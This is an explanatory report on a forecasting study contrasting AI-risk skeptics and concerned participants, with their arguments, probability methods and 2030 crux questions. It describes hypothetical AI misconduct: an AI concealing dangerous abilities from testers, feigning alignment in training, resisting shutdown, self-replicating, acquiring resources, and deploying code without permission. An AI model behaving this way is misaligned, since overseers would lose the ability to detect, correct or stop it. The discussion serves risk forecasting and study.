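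The broader definition used in 2023 weakens this argument somewhat. Wesley pointed out that reducing humanity to a few million hunter-gatherers might still count as an existential catastrophe, because their economy would be so small. Blake answered that they would have to stay that poor for a million years for it to count.

Kim also argued that a weak AI would have reason to fear people but probably couldn't kill them all, while an AI strong enough to do so would have little to fear from them. This argument is strongest against the idea that AI would kill people in self-defense, and it doesn't apply if people die as a side effect of something else the AI is doing.

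The skeptics also expect people to notice the danger and act. Kim thought regulation had become more likely since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, because governments were paying attention. James pictured people and well-behaved AIs hunting for dangerous AIs, somewhat like an immune system. One skeptic gave a low estimate partly because safety researchers gave high ones, reasoning that their alarm would lead to serious precautions.

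Finally, the skeptics gave little weight to untested theories. Gus had come to distrust thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. Blake compared the fear of AI to the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, and thought that the details of a prediction rarely turn out to be right in a complicated world. Most skeptics doubted that arguments of this kind could justify a high probability at all, though they did not claim to have refuted each argument for AI risk.

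### The concerned group's case

Wesley thought the basic argument was easy to follow. The argument is that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, that they seem to be making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want.

The concerned participants expected AI progress to continue and perhaps speed up. Xander estimated in 2023 that AI was becoming ten times more efficient every two years, and that increased spending added another factor of ten. Xander also expected AI to take over AI research. GPT-4 then cost six cents for about 650 words of text, far less than a human researcher, so a lab with an AI as good as its staff could afford to run many copies.

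Dean, a skeptic, replied that such an AI would still need chips and data centers, which take years to build. Kim asked why Google, which had plenty of money, wasn't hiring far more researchers if more research labor was so valuable. Xander answered that good researchers are scarce and take years to train, a limit that would not apply to copies of an AI. Dean's point about hardware is harder to answer, but it implies a delay of years, and the forecasts run to 2100.

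The concerned group also thinks alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, is unsolved. Stella noted that many competent people had worked on it and made very limited progress. One XPT team cited a forecasting contest in which AI had advanced faster than predicted on most tests but slower than predicted on the only one related to safety.

Stella thinks an AI trained on human data could learn to imitate people without thinking like them, just as a person can learn to predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. Such an AI could imitate people well throughout its training and then behave quite differently in a new situation.

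Central to the concerned group's view of what such an AI would do is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference. Xander argued that an AI would need the Earth's resources most in the early stages of its expansion, so it would have a reason not to leave people in charge of them, even if it didn't hate anyone. Teshi compared this to how humans have reshaped most of the planet's surface for their own purposes, with little regard for other mammals' needs. Stella added that even if most developers build AIs with limited goals, someone will eventually give a very capable one an unlimited goal, and the limited AIs may be too limited to stop it.

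Pascal suggested that an AI could address the problem of remote survivors by spending years winning public support and helping to build a world in which few people live out of reach, and only then becoming a threat. Ume thought that people's failure to imagine a workable method was poor reassurance, because an AI much cleverer than people would think of methods that they can't. This is possible but hard to evaluate, because one can always suppose an AI clever enough to get around any obstacle a skeptic names.

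The concerned participants have less faith in society's response. Riley observed that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and that governments have handled climate change badly even though many people believe it will be disastrous. Competition discourages caution, because if one company holds back, another can go ahead. A company that builds a powerful AI also keeps the profits but shares the risk with everyone, so it may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a larger chance of enormous wealth.

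They also reject the skeptics' reliance on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For a technology without precedent, it isn't clear which past events are similar. Wesley argued that because different comparisons suggest very different starting probabilities, nobody should start out extremely confident. This is a strong objection to an estimate of one in a million but a weaker one to 1%, and it doesn't by itself support 20%.

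### Multiplying the steps

When the 2023 participants named each side's best arguments, many of the skeptics chose the number of steps that extinction would require. The calculation is easy to reproduce. Suppose a forecaster lists five things that must all happen by 2100, judges each one separately, and multiplies. All the probabilities here are invented:

| Step | Judged separately | If AI progress is sudden | If AI progress is gradual |
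|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI capable of causing extinction | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Its goals conflict with human survival | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| People fail to stop it | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| It gains control of enough physical resources | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| It kills everyone | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| All five | 0.09% | 7.9% | 0.008% |

The five probabilities in the "judged separately" column multiply to 0.09%, close to the skeptics' opening median of 0.10%, even though none of the five is tiny.

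Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the forecaster has judged each step on its own, multiplying works only when the steps are independent, and they may well have a common cause. The table's last two columns assume a 20% chance that AI progress is sudden, which would leave people less time to correct mistakes and so make every step more likely. Each step's average probability across the two cases is the same as before, but the chance of all five is 1.6% (20% of 7.9% plus 80% of 0.008%), almost 18 times the original answer.

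One step can also make another less likely. If signs of dangerous goals frightened governments into action, and this cut the chance of failing to stop the AI from 30% to 10%, the original answer would drop to 0.03%.

Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that the two groups were doing the same calculation from opposite assumptions. Skeptics list what must happen for humanity to die out and assume it will otherwise survive, which Teshi called "default-success" reasoning. Concerned participants use what Teshi called "default-failure" reasoning. They assume humanity will die out unless certain things happen, and they list those things.

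A forecaster can be optimistic about each step needed for survival and still give an estimate above the concerned group's final median of 20%. Suppose survival requires five things: researchers solve alignment, every leading developer uses the solution, it keeps working as AI improves, governments stop anyone who ignores it, and nobody deliberately uses AI to destroy humanity. If each has a 95% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of extinction.

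Correlation lowers the risk in this version. If societies tend to get all five right or all five wrong, depending on their competence, the chance of extinction could be as low as 5%. In the skeptic's list, correlation can raise the risk to at most 10%, the probability of the least likely step, so in the extreme case the skeptic's list would give the higher risk.

The skeptic's list covers only one route to extinction, and any other route would add to the total probability. On the concerned list, every failure is fatal, though people often recover from failures. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps also doesn't always produce a tiny number. Joe Carlsmith used this method and estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. His first four steps, which end with power-seeking AI systems causing more than $1 trillion of damage, had probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, or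 about 14% together.

### What both groups expect by 2100

The skeptics and the concerned participants both expect AI to become very capable this century. FRI asked both groups about "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop it by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

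FRI asked the concerned group and the skeptics when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Some participants did not consider displacement a bad outcome.

Why would AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work take centuries to displace them? The skeptics gave several reasons:

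- The last few percent of tasks may matter a great deal and be the hardest to automate, as developers of self-driving cars have found.
- Physical skills may come much later than intellectual ones, and an AI would need them to gain power over resources.
- AI may run short of useful training data, since reading more text might add little.
- People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive.

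Some skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, more like the internet than like a rival species. Others expected people or other AIs to control it, or expected humans and machines to merge gradually.

Karger offered a simpler explanation in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris. The two groups may have understood the 95% threshold differently, with the concerned participants picturing a more capable AI. The groups' economic forecasts fit this explanation. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, against 2% for the skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

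FRI also asked for the probability of various outcomes by 2100. These are some of the medians, where well-being is the average score people give their own lives, out of ten, in the middle-ranked country:

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| Humans use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
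| AI or its misuse halves the population, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being falls below 4, mainly through misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being falls below 4, mainly through AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |
| Well-being stays between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Well-being rises above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Someone develops powerful AI, but few people use it | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

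The groups' estimates differ by the largest ratio for AI causing extinction by itself, and are much closer for humans using AI to cause it. The concerned participants were also nearly three times as likely to expect an excellent outcome, so the groups don't divide into optimists and pessimists. That outcome involves a score above 8, far higher than the middle-ranked country's 5.7 for 2020 to 2022. The concerned group expects AI to transform human life, for better or worse, while the skeptics give more weight to futures in which life goes on at roughly its present standard or AI sees little use.

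### Why the estimates nearly meet over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when FRI extended the period to the year 3023 and counted more kinds of harm. The question covered extinction through AI, a population less than half its 2023 level, and a well-being score below 4. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of these, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

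| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The 30% and 40% come from subtracting the table's last row from 100%. Adding up the three periods instead gives about 39% for the concerned group and nearly 40% for the skeptics. The two methods can give different results because the medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent with one another. The groups might therefore agree even more closely than the usual figures suggest, and a ten-point difference is weak evidence that they disagree.

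The concerned group thinks this century is the dangerous one and that the problem is largely solved if humanity gets through it. The skeptics expect the greatest danger in the next century. Their 20% estimate for the years after 2200 is larger than their estimate for the next century only because it covers more than eight centuries, at an average of about 2.4 percentage points per century.

Karger concluded from these answers that both groups worry about AI and mainly disagree about when it will do harm. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, found this striking. She had often heard people say they weren't worried because someone would solve the safety problem, but these skeptics seemed to expect only that things would take longer to go wrong.

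The two groups probably disagree about more than timing, because they have different harms in mind. In the forecasts for 2100, extinction makes up less than 0.1 percentage points of the skeptics' 7.6%, and most of the rest is low well-being, for example under a worldwide surveillance state. For the concerned group, extinction is by far the largest part. The published figures for later centuries don't separate extinction from the other outcomes, so a skeptic's forecast for 2150 may reflect the risk of a miserable dictatorship rather than extinction.

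At least some skeptics think extinction becomes more likely after 2100. Blake, who estimated a roughly 0.2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, had given a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform, though that figure may include other causes. A danger in the next century may be reason enough to work on AI safety, but the date matters a great deal when deciding whether to slow AI down now.

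### Two ideas of what normally happens

Rosenberg and colleagues think a broader difference in worldview underlies these forecasts. The skeptics start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants start from the fact that when humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents, many of the large mammals on most of them died out. Both groups agree that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics find it extraordinary to claim that AI would end human history, while the concerned participants find it extraordinary to claim that people would keep their place beside something more intelligent.

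A video call between Wesley and Blake shows how hard this was to argue about. Wesley described a driver who is still steering while a stuck accelerator makes the car go faster and faster. Someone who forecasts from the past would say the driver has been fine for miles and will continue to be fine. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the car would crash but expected it to unless somebody fixed the engine.

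Blake wouldn't have been surprised if humanity eventually went extinct either, but forecasting extinction by 2100 meant predicting that it would happen in a small part of the time in which it could. Blake found it suspicious that the decisive moment in human history should fall within the lifetimes of the people discussing it.

Wesley then asked whether current safeguards were good enough to control powerful AI. They didn't look sufficient to Blake, who didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how anyone could believe that and still put the risk at one in a thousand. The moderator suggested Blake was allowing for countless possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for people.

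Complexity is a reason to distrust any detailed story about the future, including one in which everyone dies. But it supports a very low estimate only if humanity usually survives unforeseen events. Humanity always has so far, which is Blake's best evidence. The two disagreed about whether that record still applies once people share the world with something more capable, so neither could use it to persuade the other.

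*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, provides some outside support for the idea that the disagreement is about how the world works rather than what people value. It used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. It traces disagreement about existential risk mainly to different beliefs about cause and effect in complex systems, especially how far people can design such systems and how far their behavior emerges on its own, and finds that moral values played little part. However, podcast guests are a different group from FRI's forecasters, and people speaking in public may not reveal everything that influences their views.

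### Is a long argument a warning sign?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that the concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, and counted this as part of the difference in worldview. One reader who commented on FRI's online summary doubted this, because the participants might trust such arguments only on AI. That could be special pleading, an exception made for an idea they are attached to. The reader accepted that if they trust such arguments on most subjects, they do have a different way of thinking, which may be right or wrong.

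Another reader thought the explanation was simpler. Nobody has built an AI that matches people at everything, no technology has killed everyone, and no supply chain has run entirely without people. A skeptic only needs to point to this record, while anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain, in several steps, why the future will be different. On this view, the concerned participants argue at length because their position requires it, whatever they think of long arguments in general.

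The objector accepted this but did not think it helped the concerned side much. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the objector said, and they don't become more reliable because their proponents have no shorter ones. The objector also argued that if careful people spend many hours on an argument and remain unpersuaded, that counts against it, and that safety researchers have a motive to believe this one, since they may be among the most important people in history if it is right. Others responded that FRI had chosen these skeptics for their low estimates, so the fact that they weren't persuaded is weaker evidence against the argument.

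The reply about precedent answers the charge of special pleading, because it gives a reason for the arguments' length that has nothing to do with bias, but it doesn't show that the arguments are sound. Their length also depends on who counts the steps. Wesley stated the case for concern in one sentence, and the skeptics can split their own calculation into as many steps as they like.

The objector also took seriously one short argument for concern, that if people create a new class of agents more powerful than themselves, those agents may come to dominate, as colonial powers did. This is a kind of base rate, though a weak one, since colonial powers, unlike AI, were not designed. The concerned group's comparison with extinct mammals is also a base rate. Both sides therefore reason from precedent but disagree about which precedent fits. FRI has suggested studying whether people who trust multi-step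 arguments about AI also trust them in other debates, and whether that trust correlates with more accurate forecasts.

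## Which events by 2030 did each side say would change its mind?

Each group expected its own peers' views to change its mind the most. The skeptics would worry more if superforecasters in general came to worry more, and the concerned participants would worry less if leading alignment researchers did. The question most likely to bring the two groups closer was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap between their risk estimates.

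### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

In the 2023 study, a crux is a question resolving by 2030 whose answer should change someone's estimate of AI risk by 2100. Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 candidates. Every two weeks, FRI picked about 11 of the most promising and turned them into quick questions that took around ten minutes each. This produced 33 quick questions. FRI also wrote four longer ones, which had fuller criteria and took about an hour each. These were about METR's findings, mass deaths caused by AI, American regulation and explosive economic growth. The growth question runs to 2070, and the other 36 resolve by 2030.

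For each crux, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and what their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it did. FRI then worked out what the estimate would be if it didn't:

estimate if not = (current estimate − chance of event × estimate if it happens) ÷ (1 − chance of event)

The formula relies on the rule that made one skeptic raise a forecast tenfold, that today's estimate should be the weighted average of the possible later ones. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of a good crux by the study's standards, and both obey the rule:

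| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0% |

Forecasters can easily break the rule by accident. A skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives an event a 10% chance, and would move to 5% if it happened has already implied a risk of at least 0.5%. FRI asked people to correct such answers and discarded six sets of forecasts that remained mathematically impossible. It also discarded seven that made catastrophe either certain or impossible if the event didn't happen, which left 634 of the 647 sets.

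Participants mostly treated an event as evidence of what the world would be like in 2030. For example, someone might worry more on learning that the United States had passed strict AI laws, even if the laws themselves reduced the risk, because Congress had probably acted in response to something alarming. The forecasts therefore don't show which events participants thought would make AI safer.

### How far a skeptic can expect to move

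A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or more. If that chance is *p*, the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is at least *p* × 1%, even if the estimate falls to zero in every other case. That average has to equal the current 0.1%, so *p* can be at most 10%. By the same reasoning, the chance of reaching the concerned group's final median of 20% can be at most 0.5%.

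A concerned participant can expect much larger changes without being inconsistent. Someone at 25% could see a 75% chance of their estimate falling to 1%, as long as it would rise close to 100% in the remaining cases. So if both sides are consistent, a large change that closes the gap is more likely to come from the concerned group.

The limit applies only to the change skeptics can expect in advance, so a small expected change is not evidence of a closed mind. If an event they thought very unlikely happens, they may have to raise their estimates a great deal.

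### Measuring what an answer is worth

FRI ranked the cruxes with two measures. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. With U for the catastrophe and C for the crux event:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *p* has moved from an old one *q*:

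D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Under log scoring, a forecaster's score is the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. VOI is how much they expect learning the answer to improve that score. FRI used logarithms because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

For the concerned participant in the table above, D is 0.0536 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or 0.0127. The most informative question would be whether AI causes the catastrophe, since the answer would move the estimate to 100% or 0%. For someone at 25%, that question has a VOI of 0.244, so the crux's VOI is about 5% of the maximum. The skeptic's crux has a VOI of 0.0023, but the maximum for someone at 1% is 0.0243, so its VOI is about 9.5% of the maximum.

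FRI built these two examples to match its results. For each participant's own most informative crux, the median was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. These figures probably overstate how informative the cruxes are, because they use each person's highest result from more than 30 rough forecasts, and the highest of many rough numbers tends to be too high.

Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people:

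VOD = gap now − [P(C) × gap if C + P(not C) × gap if not C]

The gap between two estimates *a* and *b* is D(a, b) + D(b, a). The two people usually also disagree about P(C), so FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds. VOD is positive if the two should end up closer together and negative if they should end up further apart.

In FRI's illustration, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and puts the risk of doom at 60% whether or not it arrives. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance and puts the risk at 60% with AGI, 0.4% without it and 1% overall. Combining their odds on AGI, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, gives a 50% chance. The gap between their risk estimates is 1.281 now and would be zero if AGI arrives and about 1.530 if it doesn't, so the expected gap is 0.765. VOD is the expected reduction in the gap, 0.516, or about 40% of the present gap.

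### What METR would have to find

METR was called ARC Evals at the time of the study. The question asks whether it, or a project with similar goals, will conclude by December 31, 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can do all of the following:

- **Replicate:** make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help.
- **Acquire resources:** independently obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need to run and replicate.
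- **Evade deactivation:** resist attempts to shut them down when they are operating outside a controlled environment.

The project must show these abilities in real-world conditions or in close simulations of them, and it decides what counts as effective. If projects disagree, a panel of experts determines the projects' majority view.

The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic gave it 1%. Answers ranged from 3% to 60% in the concerned group and from 0.0001% to 25% among the skeptics. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, this question, in its quick or longer version, was the one that would most narrow the gap between them. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

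To show the size of the effect, Rosenberg and colleagues use the pair in the middle of the ranking by percentage narrowing:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

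Blake's and Yael's chances combine to 22.2%. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the gap should shrink by 5.35%, which FRI expresses as a fall from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Weighting the two possible gaps without logarithms gives about 21.7 percentage points.

Yael doesn't expect the answer to change her own estimate on average. The expected gap shrinks because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does. Their combined chance is therefore lower than hers, which gives more weight to the case where she becomes less worried. For the same reason, the answer should narrow the gap more for pairs who disagree more about how likely the finding is. Flint, a skeptic, gave it a 1% chance, while Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. FRI calculates that the answer would close 23% of the gap between their estimates of extinction risk.

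If METR does not find these abilities by 2030, the concerned participants would become somewhat less worried and the skeptics would barely change, so the two sides would still disagree. If it does, both Blake (skeptical) and Yael (concerned) would become more worried, but Yael's estimate would rise much more, widening the gap.

Some skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would go from an estimate of 0.1% to 1%. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, because the finding would suggest that people were building independent agents they could not easily control. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, fearing that one mistake or one angry person could release an AI that spread like a virus and nobody could track down.

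FRI also calculated how much skeptics would learn if the concerned group was right about the chance of each event. The METR question then rose from eighth to second on the skeptics' list, and its median VOI was about 120 times higher than under the skeptics' own probabilities.

The concerned group disagreed about what the finding would mean. Five members would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but Ume's would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a dangerous AI clever enough to escape would probably hide its abilities, and testers would be unwise to let it try, so an AI that openly demonstrated such abilities would probably be safe. Zoe would also be a little less worried, because the finding would show testers were doing their job well.

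Other participants distrusted the wording. Ash, James and Blake thought a model might meet the criteria in a weak or technical way, and Eve suspected that safety organizations have incentives to announce such a result. Blake would have given a far lower probability to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. "Evade deactivation" could mean keeping spare copies running, or breaking into well-guarded data centers, which would be much harder.

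### What each group most wanted to know

These are the questions resolving by 2030 that ranked highest for at least one group, with each group's median estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Each figure is a separate median, so a group's estimates in a row may not average to its starting estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | If it happens | If not | Skeptics: chance | If it happens | If not |
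|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war with each other for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group confirm an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
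| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| AI autonomously and intentionally changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 2% | 20% | 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable their own AI, which cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
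| An intergovernmental AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Most of the concerned group's top questions were about alignment: whether researchers become more hopeful or find a solution, and whether AI develops abilities that would make a misaligned system dangerous. The skeptics were more interested in lethal technology and in AI that had sought power. They doubted that AI could kill everyone, so progress in technology that could do so would matter to them. For the question about developers disabling an AI, a single act such as taking over a bank account, manipulating people, hacking, or trying to spread would count as seeking power.

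The intergovernmental body would need a budget of at least $20 million, a mission to promote and verify AI standards, and leaders who, in the view of alignment organizations, understood existential risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' top cruxes did not overlap, apart from peers' opinions. This conclusion depends partly on how the cruxes are ranked. For the skeptics, the METR question ranked eighth by median value of information (VOI) but second by share of the maximum possible VOI, at 0.90%. Since it was also among the concerned group's top questions, the overlap may be larger than the published lists show.

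Each group had only 11 people, so most of the exact rankings mean little. FRI tested the rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing repeats. The concerned group's leading questions usually stayed near the top. For the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but much of the order further down was noise.

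### Trusting one's own side

For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people much like its own members would change their estimates. The median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster's reached 5%, up from 0.38% in 2022. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah said their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe had halved.

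Skeptics gave somewhat less weight to alignment researchers' views than concerned participants gave to superforecasters' views. The question about superforecasters gave the median concerned participant 0.43% of the maximum information, while the one about alignment researchers gave the median skeptic none. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. Gus saw no reason to follow people who reasoned so differently from him and had not convinced him so far, though his response would depend on why they had changed their minds.

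FRI thinks participants would treat a change of mind among their peers as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply conform. That seems reasonable, but it makes these cruxes less useful for settling the argument, because they don't identify the evidence that would persuade the first participants to change their minds.

The question about alignment researchers was also the one most likely to push the groups apart. Riley put the risk at 30% and gave the researchers a 20% chance of becoming less worried. If they did, Riley would drop to 15%, and if they didn't, Riley would rise to 33.8%. Claire, a skeptic, gave it a 1% chance and would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Their combined chance of the researchers becoming less worried is below Riley's own, as it was below Yael's for the METR question, but here the less likely outcome is the one that would lower Riley's estimate. FRI therefore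 expects their gap to grow from 30 percentage points to about 33.

### Unlikely events that would matter a great deal

An event that a person considers very unlikely has a low VOI, even if it would change their mind a lot. FRI therefore made a separate list of "red flags" and "green flags", events that would greatly raise or lower someone's estimate, however likely the event was.

The skeptics' biggest red flag was a pair of escalating disasters. First, AI would have to kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage within three days. Within three years, a second event would have to kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion of damage. In the longer version of the question, the same kind of panel as for existential catastrophe would decide whether AI was the cause, and stock market losses would not count. The median skeptic gave the two disasters a 0.25%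 chance and would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe to 1.3% if both happened.

The concerned group answered this question twice. In the quick version, the median participant's risk estimate would have moved to 37% after such disasters. In the hour-long version it was 17%, meaning the same disasters would lower the estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have expected disasters to provoke a serious response, but a reversal this large is a reason to be careful with all the conditional forecasts, especially those made in ten minutes.

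The regulation questions raise the same doubt. They were based on 12 policy ideas listed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In the quick version, the median skeptic gave a 15% chance that the United States would be implementing at least four of them by 2030. In the longer version, the median chance of at least five was 50%, though at least five cannot be more likely than at least four. The skeptics may have changed their minds between the two questions, perhaps because of the news that spring.

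A solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median estimate the most, to 2%. A useful language model that could never describe violence would lower it to 8%, if its developers had robust theoretical reasons to think it would never fail. Several participants cared mainly about the theory, because it would mean researchers understood these models much better. The skeptics would lower their estimates in response to events that slowed AI down. A collapse in corporate investment would halve their median to 0.05%.

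### Events that would change little

Six of the quick questions had no value to the median participant in either group. They covered American economic growth, academic articles and apps made by AI, political polarization over AI, compulsory testing, and two forms of evidence for instrumental convergence.

More than half the participants in each group saw little connection between AI risk and whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. This was surprising because people often discuss economic growth as a sign of transformative AI, but some participants pointed out that growth had been that fast in the late 1990s.

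The question about world output growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was the most informative for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum. But the 22 participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten would worry more if it happened, eight would worry less, and four would not change their estimates. Vincent's estimate would rise to 60%, because an AI capable of such growth would also be capable of great harm. Stella's would fall to 1%, because the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so such growth would show that people could control very powerful systems.

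A question may also score low because of its wording. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but Ume thought four peer-reviewed examples of it would be easy to produce, and Wesley thought the outcome would depend entirely on who judged them.

The remaining forecasts below give the chance of each event, then the group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if that event happens. They include only the longer versions of the disaster and regulation questions.

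| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| **AI abilities** | | |
| AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions | 33%, then 26% | 19%, then 0.20% |
| AI provides the key to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | 10%, then 20% | 20%, then 0.12% |
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65%, then 25% | 70%, then 0.12% |
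| AI, unasked, writes software better at writing AI and deploys it without permission | 10%, then 30% | 2%, then 0.21% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, then 32% | 2%, then 0.30% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 20%, then 25% | 5%, then 0.20% |
| AI alone writes five review articles in good journals and five top-ten Apple apps | 20%, then 21% | 5%, then 0.20% |
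| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15%, then 18% | 5%, then 0.22% |
| Four peer-reviewed examples show instrumental convergence in different domains | 65%, then 21% | 14%, then 0.15% |
| A capable language model can never describe violence | 10%, then 8% | 5%, then 0.10% |
| **Harm and conflict** | | |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17%, then 32% | 3%, then 0.25% |
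| AI causes two escalating disasters | 5%, then 17% | 0.25%, then 1.3% |
| Half of the ten costliest cyberattacks use AI, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 20%, then 21% | 10%, then 0.12% |
| China and Taiwan are in armed conflict | 30%, then 22% | 25%, then 0.20% |
| **Policy, business and opinion** | | |
| An enforced international agreement pauses AI development for six months | 5%, then 9% | 3%, then 0.09% |
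| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80%, then 21% | 10%, then 0.10% |
| The US adopts five of Muehlhauser's 12 ideas | 36%, then 18% | 50%, then 0.10% |
| One of the top four AI labs is in a non-democracy | 10%, then 23.8% | 20%, then 0.18% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12%, then 10% | 5%, then 0.05% |
| Technology and communications exceed 70% of the S&P 500 | 20%, then 24% | 1%, then 0.12% |
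| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25%, then 25% | 10%, then 0.10% |
| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5%, then 25% | 5%, then 0.13% |
| One US party's voters are twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20%, then 30% | 20%, then 0.12% |
| At least 40% of a panel from four other sciences accept instrumental convergence | 50%, then 21% | 30%, then 0.13% |

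FRI did not ask what people would think if several of these events happened together. A skeptic who would barely react to any one of them might react strongly to five.

### Did interviewing experts produce better questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran another search for informative questions from May 2022 to October 2023, described in *Conditional trees*. Researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Eight superforecasters then gave the conditional forecasts needed to calculate each question's value of information (VOI) for human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the questions from the interviews that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the AI questions with the most activity on two forecasting platforms.

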